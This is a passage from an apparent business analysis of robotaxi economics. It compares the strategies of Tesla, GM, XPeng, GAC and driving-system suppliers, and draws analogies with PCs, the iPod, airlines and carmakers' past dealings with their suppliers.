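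Tesla told analysts in July that it did not plan to work with outside ride-hailing platforms in the near term, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. It keeps the whole fare but has no human drivers to call on at peak times. Its plan for owners to lend their cars to the network could fill that gap. In the earlier rush-hour example, a robotaxi that is busy only at the peak loses $72 a day, while a parked private car costs Tesla nothing. But many owners will want to use their cars on Friday evening, when riders need them too.

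Tesla owners cannot yet lend out their cars as robotaxis. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving work, expects some customers' cars to be able to do this around the second quarter of 2027. Tesla also wants to sell Cybercabs by the end of 2026, though *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that buyers could not use them at first. Selling the cars would shift the cost of the fleet, and the losses from idle cars, from Tesla to its customers.

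### Carmakers in China

XPeng, an electric carmaker in Guangzhou, has the plan closest to Tesla's. In November 2025 it announced three robotaxi models and a trial service for 2026, using its own chips and a driving system that relies on cameras without lidar. It planned to find some riders through partners, the first of which was Amap, a map app owned by the technology group Alibaba that also sells rides.

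GAC, a state-owned carmaker in the same city, has a small stake in almost every part of the robotaxi business. With the internet company Tencent, it founded ON TIME, a ride-hailing platform that has offered both robotaxis and human-driven cars since 2022. GAC also builds cars for Pony.ai and invested $27 million in the company in 2023. Its joint venture with Toyota is a partner with Toyota and Pony.ai in a company that supplies robotaxis, with planned funding of more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). GAC would lose little if robotaxis failed, though none of these stakes would make it rich if they succeeded. It should also benefit from the preference for local brands that Pony.ai's chief executive described.

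Economic models suggest that a platform with both robotaxis and drivers copes best with peaks in demand, so a carmaker that owns one seems well placed. But the ride-hailing platform ON TIME lost more than 600 million yuan in each of the three years before its 2024 stock market listing. CaoCao, the ride-hailing company of the carmaker Geely, started trial robotaxi rides in two cities in 2025. In 2024, it received more than four fifths of its fares through other companies' apps, which charge for sending riders.

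### GM sells self-driving to car owners

GM kept the driving technology when it gave up the robotaxis. In September 2026 Barra told Fortune (2026) that Cruise had still produced useful technology and talent. GM had lost some of that talent in the job cuts of February 2025, and by August it was trying to rehire former Cruise employees, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers.

GM's plan depends on eyes-off driving, in which the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver can look away. GM's present system, Super Cruise, steers on highways but requires the driver to watch the road. In October 2025, GM announced that eyes-off highway driving would arrive in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV that sells in small numbers. A year later, it extended the plan to its pickups and other large SUVs, its most profitable vehicles, but gave no date, according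 to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

The wider plan makes better use of what GM has. GM's factories were little help in robotaxis, but it already has customers for its cars, whom a supplier of driving systems could reach only through a carmaker. Research on a driving system also costs about the same whether GM sells it with 10,000 cars or a million. Haq (2026), who leads GM's work on self-driving, describes the aim in *Building the driver of the future* as one common design for gas and electric vehicles.

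The bank UBS estimates that GM's digital revenue will rise from $3.2 billion in 2026 to $9.6 billion by 2036, according to Claims Journal. The consultancy PwC puts the margin on software-related services at 30% to 40%, against about 10% on vehicles. At the software margins, the extra $6.4 billion of annual revenue would bring in $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion of profit a year. GM would need five to seven years of that profit to earn back Cruise's $13.4 billion of losses. The UBS estimate covers all of GM's digital services, so only part of the growth would come from automated driving.

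If a customer pays $40 a month for a subscription and GM keeps 35% as profit, GM earns only $168 a year from it. The Waymo car described earlier leaves about $41,000 a year before research costs, about as much as 245 subscriptions. But GM does not have to own, clean or insure the cars, and it sells about 4 million vehicles a year.

It is uncertain how many people will pay. Some industry executives told Reuters (in a report carried by Claims Journal) that handing control back and forth between car and driver raises difficult safety and liability questions, and that too few buyers may want the feature. The hardware also costs more. Chilton (2026) notes in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* that GM's eyes-off system needs lidar, which Super Cruise does not use. Ford has made a similar bet: it kept developing driver assistance itself after closing Argo, and it plans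 its own eyes-off system for 2028.

### From a subscription to a fare

Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, thinks this route leads back to robotaxis. "Ultimately, the two converge," he told Business Insider in June 2026 (quoted in Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). GM will start with highways and add other roads until its cars can drive everywhere a robotaxi fleet can. Anderson used to run Tesla's Autopilot programme, and his argument resembles Tesla's.

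To earn anything from rides, GM would need cars that can drive with nobody inside, since they have to reach the passenger. Eyes-off driving doesn't require this, because the person at the wheel can take over when prompted. The cars would also have to drive beyond highways. The average Waymo trip in California is 4.25 miles, and hardly any trip that short begins and ends on a highway. Chilton reports that GM hopes its cars will one day run errands alone. A car that can collect groceries with nobody on board could probably collect a stranger too, so that feature would show progress toward robotaxi service better than highway mileage would.

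GM would then need permits for driverless service in each city, staff to help cars that get stuck, and someone to pay when a driverless car crashes. To get riders, it would have to build an app or pay a platform such as Uber. It would also have to own a fleet, which Barra said in 2024 was not GM's core business, or use cars lent by their owners.

GM could earn a lot from lending if owners agreed to it. Suppose 400,000 people subscribe at $40 a month, which brings in $192 million a year, and one in twenty of them lends out their car for five $20 rides a day. If GM took 20% of those fares, it would collect $146 million a year from those 20,000 cars, before paying for remote help and accidents.

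The deal is less attractive for owners. Uber might keep $25 of the $100 a day in fares and GM $20, and charging and servicing would cost about $8 if the car drove as many empty miles as Waymo's do. The owner would have less than $50 a day to cover insurance, cleaning and about 15,000 extra miles a year. The owner of an Escalade IQ, which costs around $130,000, seems unlikely to accept that, though someone with a cheaper electric Chevrolet might.

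GM's share would also depend on how many other carmakers had reached the same point. If Tesla, Ford and Hyundai owners could all lend out similar cars, Uber could choose between them, and GM would have to accept a smaller cut. Private cars and robotaxis could end up using similar technology while most of the ride revenue went to the platform and to riders. CBT News points out that the two businesses could also coexist, with carmakers selling subscriptions and other companies selling rides.

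### Buying the driving system

Many carmakers don't want to develop a driving system, and they can buy one, or large parts of one, from suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Israeli company Mobileye or the British start-up Wayve. After Argo closed, Volkswagen chose Mobileye's system for a self-driving version of its ID. Buzz van. In 2025 it agreed with Uber to put thousands of the vans on Uber's platform over ten years, starting in Los Angeles. Nissan picked Wayve's software for its driver assistance. Nissan and Wayve also partnered with Uber in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026).

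The main advantage of using a shared supplier is that carmakers split the development cost. If a driving system costs $2 billion a year to develop and one carmaker fits it to 400,000 cars a year, the cost is $5,000 a car. A supplier with five such customers has to recover only $1,000 a car.

The supplier may want a share of revenue as well as a price per car. Mercedes has agreed to share software revenue with Nvidia, which its chief executive, Ola Källenius, defended in 2023 as a way to get the chips at a low price up front. Mercedes took less risk but gave up part of the income that carmakers hope to get from self-driving. A carmaker that buys the system also loses some control over it. Executives and analysts told Reuters that carmakers had struggled with software partly because they had left so much of it to suppliers, and GM is designing its new central computer in-house for that reason.

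Competition between suppliers could return some of the profit to carmakers. Suppose buyers would pay $5,000 for eyes-off driving and the hardware and support cost $1,500, leaving a surplus of $3,500. If there is only one supplier, and it can't reach those buyers any other way, the bargaining formula gives each side $1,750. Now suppose a second supplier has a system that buyers value at $500 less, and would sell it at its cost of $1,500. The carmaker could earn $3,000 with the second supplier, so it would split only the remaining $500 with the first. An equal split gives the first supplier $250 and the carmaker $3,250.

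The carmaker keeps its $3,250 only while other carmakers lack the feature. Once competitors can license the same systems, one will charge $4,000, another $3,000, and the price will fall towards $1,500. Most of the gain then goes to car buyers, much as with earlier features such as automatic emergency braking. A carmaker could protect itself for a few years with an exclusive licence, but a supplier that could otherwise sell to everyone would charge a lot for it.

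In robotaxis, having several suppliers of driving systems would help carmakers even less. An operator that could choose between driving systems could also choose between cars. The profit would then go to whichever company was still hard to replace, most likely the one with the riders, or to the riders through lower fares. Volkswagen would do better if few other vans suited driverless service.

Switching suppliers is also harder in practice than in the example. A carmaker designs a model's sensors, wiring and computer around one system and may sell that model for six or seven years. Once it has signed, it risks hold-up until the next model. Long fixed-price contracts would only partly help, because nobody knows what the software will be able to do in five years.

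Suppliers also have to be willing to sell. Modern Robotics & A.I. lists four companies with robotaxis in Las Vegas: Motional, Zoox, Waymo and Tesla. But so far only Tesla's driving system is in cars sold to private buyers, and only in Tesla's own cars. Waymo and Toyota have discussed putting Waymo's system in cars for private buyers. If they agreed, Toyota would get a system with a much longer driverless record than any its rivals could buy, and Waymo could charge more for it.

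### The routes compared

| Route | Carmaker | Money committed | Control | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a developer | GM, with Cruise | More than $10 billion | About 80% from 2022, later 100% | GM ended the robotaxi service in 2024 |
| Sharing a developer | Ford and Volkswagen, with Argo AI | $1 billion promised by Ford; $2.6 billion in cash and assets from Volkswagen | Equal stakes | Closed in 2022 |
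| Sharing, then taking over | Hyundai, with Motional | About $2.9 billion by 2024 | Majority, but Uber has the riders | Small driverless service in Las Vegas |
| Owning every layer | Tesla | Not reported separately | Complete | More than 1,300 robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida |
| Owning the car and the system | XPeng | Not reported separately | Amap brings riders | Trial service announced for 2026 |
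| Small stakes in several layers | GAC | $27 million in Pony.ai, plus joint ventures | Partial in each | Robotaxis on ON TIME, which lost money up to its listing |
| Selling self-driving to car owners | GM | Probably several hundred million dollars a year | Car, system and customer | Eyes-off driving due in 2028 |
| Licensing the system | Volkswagen, Nissan, Mercedes | Mostly undisclosed | Car, and the customer if the buyer is private | Ride services at an early stage |

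The table can't give a success rate for any route, because most rows describe a single company and only two of the eight have ended. The cases also influenced each other. Ford, Aptiv and GM all withdrew between 2022 and 2024, when investors had lost much of their enthusiasm for self-driving, and each withdrawal made the next easier to explain. Cruise might still be running if it had avoided the 2023 crash. If Hyundai had left Motional in 2024, as Aptiv did, every developer in the table that a carmaker had bought or shared would now count as a failure, and nobody would know whether Motional's cars could have driven the Strip on their own.

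## What computers, phones and airlines suggest

Only a few robotaxi companies have lasted long enough to learn from, so people often compare the industry with older ones. Their conclusions tend to depend on which industry they choose. Companies that assembled personal computers earned little, and airlines earn little too, whereas carmakers kept most of the value of their industry even after they handed much of the work to suppliers.

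### Notebook computers and the iPod

Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, used "teardown" reports, in which analysts take a product apart and price its components. They subtracted the cost of parts and assembly from the estimated wholesale price to get the gross profit of the company whose name was on the product. On an iPod that sold for $299 in 2005, distributors and shops took about $75 and parts and assembly cost $144, which left Apple $80, or 36% of the wholesale price. Hewlett-Packard (HP) made a gross profit of $333, or 28%, on a notebook computer that sold for $1,399.

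Companies still have to pay for research, marketing and administration out of gross profit. They differ much more in operating margin, the share of revenue left after those costs. The figures below are for whole companies in 2005, because suppliers do not publish their profit on each product.

| Company | Part in the product | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Notebook's operating system | 36.6% |
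| Intel | Notebook's main processor | 31.1% |
| PortalPlayer | iPod's main chip | 20.4% |
| Apple | iPod's design, software and brand | 11.8% |
| HP | Notebook's brand | 4.0% |
| Toshiba | iPod's hard drive | 3.8% |
| Inventec Appliances | iPod's assembly | 3.1% |
| HP's four contract manufacturers | Notebook's assembly | 2.4% on average |

The parts from Microsoft and Intel came to about 30% of the notebook's wholesale price, or roughly $357. At their usual margins, the two companies would have made $110 to $130 in operating profit on those parts. HP, at its usual 4% margin, would have made $48 on the whole machine.

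IBM set the standard for the PC, but by the late 1980s it had lost control of that standard to Microsoft and Intel. Microsoft eventually held over 90% of its market and Intel 80% of its own, while no PC maker held even 20%. An HP owner could switch to a Dell and keep using the same programs, but leaving Windows was much harder.

Many people expect the owner of the best driving system to do to carmakers what Microsoft did to HP. *Disruption Through Complements* (Adner and Lieberman, 2021) describes several possible futures without predicting any of them. In one, the car's "brain" becomes its most valuable part and carmakers become mere assemblers. In others, riders choose a platform instead of a car brand, Waymo or Uber has its own cars built under contract, or shared cars shrink the market because each one serves more people.

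The robotaxi industry has few good driving systems and many carmakers, much as the PC industry had few operating systems and many PC makers. But a driving system, unlike Windows, has to be adapted to each car model, and riders can switch to another app in seconds. Microsoft could sell copies of Windows worldwide without buying computers, while Waymo has to pay for every car and build its service city by city. The company that drives a robotaxi also has to answer for injuries and deaths, whereas Microsoft had little liability when a PC crashed.

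The iPod is a better match for Waymo's present business. HP sold to the customer and bought Windows from a supplier, but Waymo sells to the customer and buys the cars, which puts the carmaker in Toshiba's position. Toshiba's hard drive made up 51% of the iPod's factory cost. In the earlier per-car account, the $50,000 base vehicle is about 56% of the $90,000 robotaxi. Toshiba was the only major producer of such small drives when Apple began the project, but it had little bargaining power because the drive was a standard part. A carmaker that is the only one with a suitable car ready could likewise gain little lasting bargaining power from it.

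PortalPlayer earned far more than Toshiba but was in much more danger, because Apple's assemblers accounted for 93% of its sales in 2005. Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips in 2006, and Nvidia bought the struggling company. Zeekr faces the same risk with the Ojai van, which it makes only for Waymo, although it belongs to a large carmaking group that could survive losing that business.

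Apple's customers also had a reason to stay that Waymo's riders lack. Songs from the iTunes Store came with copy protection that Apple would not let other companies use, so people who had bought many of them had a reason to make their next player an iPod too. The study is also small, covering two iPods and two notebooks. Gross margins on the iPods were on average about 9 percentage points higher than on the notebooks, less than half the standard deviation among large electronics companies, so the operating margins and the reasons behind them are stronger evidence.

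Apple later used a similar arrangement for its phones, with the Taiwanese company Foxconn as its main assembler. Foxconn now wants to build electric cars for other companies, and a consortium it started had 2,735 partners in 2024, according to *Revisiting Disruption* (MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae, 2024). But the paper found very few companies able to build whole cars under contract, and those built only small numbers. Apple gave up its own car project in 2024. Until a contract manufacturer can build cars in large numbers, Waymo has to buy from companies that have their own brands and millions of other customers, and these can refuse a bad deal more easily than Inventec could.

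### Airlines

The airlines' trade association, IATA, and the consultancy McKinsey have compared profits across aviation for about two decades. They use economic profit, which is profit minus the cost of capital, or what investors could have earned elsewhere at the same risk. According to Aviation News' *Aviation in 2026*, IATA forecast that airlines would earn 6.8% on their invested capital in 2026, against a cost of capital of 8.2%. Airlines would report a profit but make an economic loss of 1.4 cents on every dollar invested.

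Airlines as a group have earned less than their cost of capital every year since at least 1996. From 2012 to 2019 the shortfall averaged 2.4 percentage points, or $17.9 billion a year, according to Jackson (2022) in *Aviation value chain unbalanced*. IATA (2022) found that over the same years, the booking systems that connect airlines with travel agents earned returns above their cost of capital equal to 8.5% of revenue, and the companies that handle baggage and aircraft on the ground earned 5.1%. In an earlier study of 2004 to 2011, every other part of the aviation value chain had higher returns than the airlines, according to CAPA's *Airline profitability*.

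The latest edition, McKinsey's *Which aviation subsectors are flying high and which face turbulence*, shows a less simple pattern in 2024 data. Six of its 11 kinds of aviation business made an economic profit, led by freight forwarders, companies that lease out aircraft, and booking systems. The three biggest losers were airlines, airports, and the manufacturers of aircraft and engines. Ground handlers had slipped to a loss of about $270 million. Aviation as a whole lost roughly $14 billion, so airlines were not simply passing their profit to the other businesses.

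IATA has an interest in the view that airlines are squeezed by their suppliers. IATA's *Which Aviation Subsectors are Flying High, and Which Face Turbulence?* (2026), a shorter version of the same analysis, mentions the airlines' large losses but leaves out those of the airports and manufacturers. The omission matters for robotaxis because the aircraft manufacturer is the carmaker's counterpart. The airline comparison gives a reason to expect low profits for operators, but no reason to expect high ones for carmakers.

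The businesses that profit from airlines also have counterparts in robotaxis. Uber's app does much the same job as an airline booking system, and investors who bought robotaxis and rented them to operators would be like aircraft lessors. But a lessor can take a plane back from a failing airline and rent it to another, while a robotaxi fitted with one company's sensors is of little use to a rival.

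*The State of Aviation 2025* (2025) attributes the airlines' poor returns to price-sensitive passengers, strong competition, low barriers to entry and high barriers to exit. Rules can also make it difficult for airlines to merge. Robotaxi riders can compare prices as easily as airline passengers can. An operator with idle cars also has the same reason to cut fares as an airline with empty seats, because an extra ride costs only about $4 in the account for one car.

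The account for one car left out the cost of capital. A $90,000 robotaxi that wears out evenly over five years ties up $45,000 on average. At the airlines' 8.2%, investors would want about $3,700 a year, or $10 a day, which reduces the $113 left each day to $103. At 18 rides a day, the fare that covers all these costs is then about $14.30. If competition pushed fares down from $20 to that level, the operator would earn what a barely adequate airline earns and have nothing left for research, while the carmaker would still have its $50,000.

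Robotaxis differ from airlines mainly in how hard it is to enter the market. A new airline can lease planes and hire trained pilots, but a new robotaxi operator cannot yet get a proven driving system as easily. The comparison will fit better if companies such as Nuro and Pony.ai sell good systems to anyone who wants to run a fleet. The density effect also protects an established robotaxi operator, since a newcomer with 50 cars cannot match the pickup times of a fleet of 1,000.

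Even in aviation, size and a direct relationship with customers help. In North America, low-cost airlines did much worse in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. McKinsey suggests that the big carriers could match them with basic fares while earning more from premium seats and loyalty programmes. Just over a third of airlines worldwide earned more than their cost of capital in 2024, so an operator can do well in an industry that does badly. This is another reason for Waymo to want its own app in Austin and Atlanta.

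### How carmakers kept control

In the late 1990s carmakers tried to make their own industry more like the computer industry. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) explains why they tried and why they stopped. It relies mainly on interviews that a research team held with managers and engineers at nine carmakers and many large suppliers, mostly between 1998 and 2003. These interviews record what people believed before they knew the outcome. The study adds 22 interviews from 2012 and 2013.

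Carmakers were under pressure from Toyota, whose factories were more efficient, and from investors, who disliked how much capital carmakers used. Consultants told them to concentrate on what they did best and let suppliers design and build large modules, such as a complete instrument panel, seat or front end. GM turned its parts business into a separate company, Delphi, in 1999, and Ford did the same with Visteon a year later. Ford's chief executive wanted Ford to become a "consumer services company", so it bought a car-repair chain and other businesses.

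The plan was in trouble within a few years. Purchasing managers feared that a supplier in charge of a whole module could use that position to demand better terms. Engineers doubted the suppliers' designs and often redid the work themselves. Suppliers complained that carmakers ignored their ideas and paid them too little to improve. Fiat had dropped the strategy by 2001. Ford closed its modularity task force in 2003 and had ended almost all its ventures into services by 2004. Carmakers kept buying parts from outside but took back control of the design. The share of seats they bought complete from one supplier fell from 70% in 2005 to 30% in 2015.

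Carmakers' share of the industry's value was 70% to 80% or more from 1984 to 2004, and it hardly changed while they handed over so much of the work to other companies. MacDuffie and Jacobides explain in *How to Drive Value Your Way* that this is stock-market value, so it reflects what investors expected as well as what the companies earned. That value has shifted a great deal since then, and at the end of 2023 Tesla was worth more than seven of the largest established carmakers combined.

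Jacobides and colleagues trace the carmakers' control to advantages that suppliers could not easily take over. The carmaker certifies that the car meets safety rules and bears most of the legal liability if it fails. It makes thousands of parts work together, and it owns the designs of many of them, so a supplier's tooling often fits only one customer. Buyers choose a car by its brand, and the carmaker controls the dealers who sell it. New models also take four to six years, which gave Ford time to change its mind before the suppliers became too strong.

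Batteries have since provided a test of this explanation. Four companies made 77% of the world's electric-car batteries in 2022, the kind of concentration that made Intel rich, but making a scarce and essential part was not enough for them to take control from carmakers. MacDuffie and colleagues found that battery makers have shown no wish to take on legal liability for the whole car, and that people still buy a Tesla for its brand.

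Unlike a battery maker, Waymo has accepted that responsibility, at least for how the car drives. After the 2023 crash, Cruise bore the penalties even though GM had built the cars. Waymo also does the final integration of its American cars in Mesa, passengers ask for a Waymo rather than a Jaguar, and there are no dealers. Most of the things that kept carmakers in charge of private cars therefore belong to the operator in the robotaxi business, which counts against carmakers there.

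Carmakers still have a part in robotaxis because they design the car to protect its passengers in a crash, and Toyota will also install Waymo's hardware. In privately owned cars, carmakers still have the brand, the dealers and most of the liability, so GM's plan to sell eyes-off driving to its own customers fits their history better than Cruise did.

Carmakers are weak in software. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in 2023 that 150 companies had written the software in its cars and that the programs could not communicate with each other. Carmakers have already lost some control of the dashboard to phones. Toyota resisted Apple's and Google's in-car systems for years, then relented when customers gave higher ratings to cars that worked well with their phones. In 2015 Jacobides and his co-authors thought self-driving technology was unlikely to weaken the carmakers' role. By 2024 they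 were less sure, and wrote that carmakers were much less well placed for self-driving and shared cars than for electric ones.

### What each comparison requires

At a $20 fare, a robotaxi leaves $103 a day after its own costs and the cost of capital. Who would get most of that money depends on whether the industry develops like computers, phones or airlines. The table lists the main recipient in each case and what the market would have to look like.

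| Comparison | Market it requires | Who gets most of the $103 | Nearest case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook PC | One or two driving systems that work in almost any car, and many competing fleets that need them | Owner of the driving system | Nuro, though Uber can look for other suppliers |
| iPod | One company with a scarce driving system and its own app, and several carmakers to buy from | Operator | Waymo in San Francisco |
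| Airlines | Several equally good driving systems that any fleet can buy | Riders, through lower fares | Las Vegas, which has four robotaxi companies, though each has its own system |
| Private cars | Carmakers that fit the driving system, answer for crashes and attract riders with their own brand | Carmaker | Tesla |

If fleets in the notebook case kept only HP's 4% of their fares, they would have about $14 of the $103 a day, and the driving system's owner could take the other $89. In the airline case, nobody in the industry would get the $103. The carmaker would earn an ordinary margin in every case but the last. The first three cases differ mainly in which other company does well, or whether any does.

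A market can shift from one of these patterns to another. IBM controlled the PC before Microsoft and Intel did. Waymo in San Francisco could move from the iPod's situation to the airlines' if two or three rivals caught up with its driving system. Different cities could also be in different situations at the same time. If a carmaker signs a six-year supply deal, the comparison it relied on may no longer apply by the end.

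Carmakers have already made one expensive mistake by comparing cars to computers. Managers at one of the three big American carmakers required engineers to read *Design Rules*, a book about modularity in computers. Carliss Baldwin, who co-wrote the book, later told Jacobides and colleagues that she and her co-author had worried more about carmakers losing power to suppliers, as IBM had, than about "the possibility that the framework just didn't fit".
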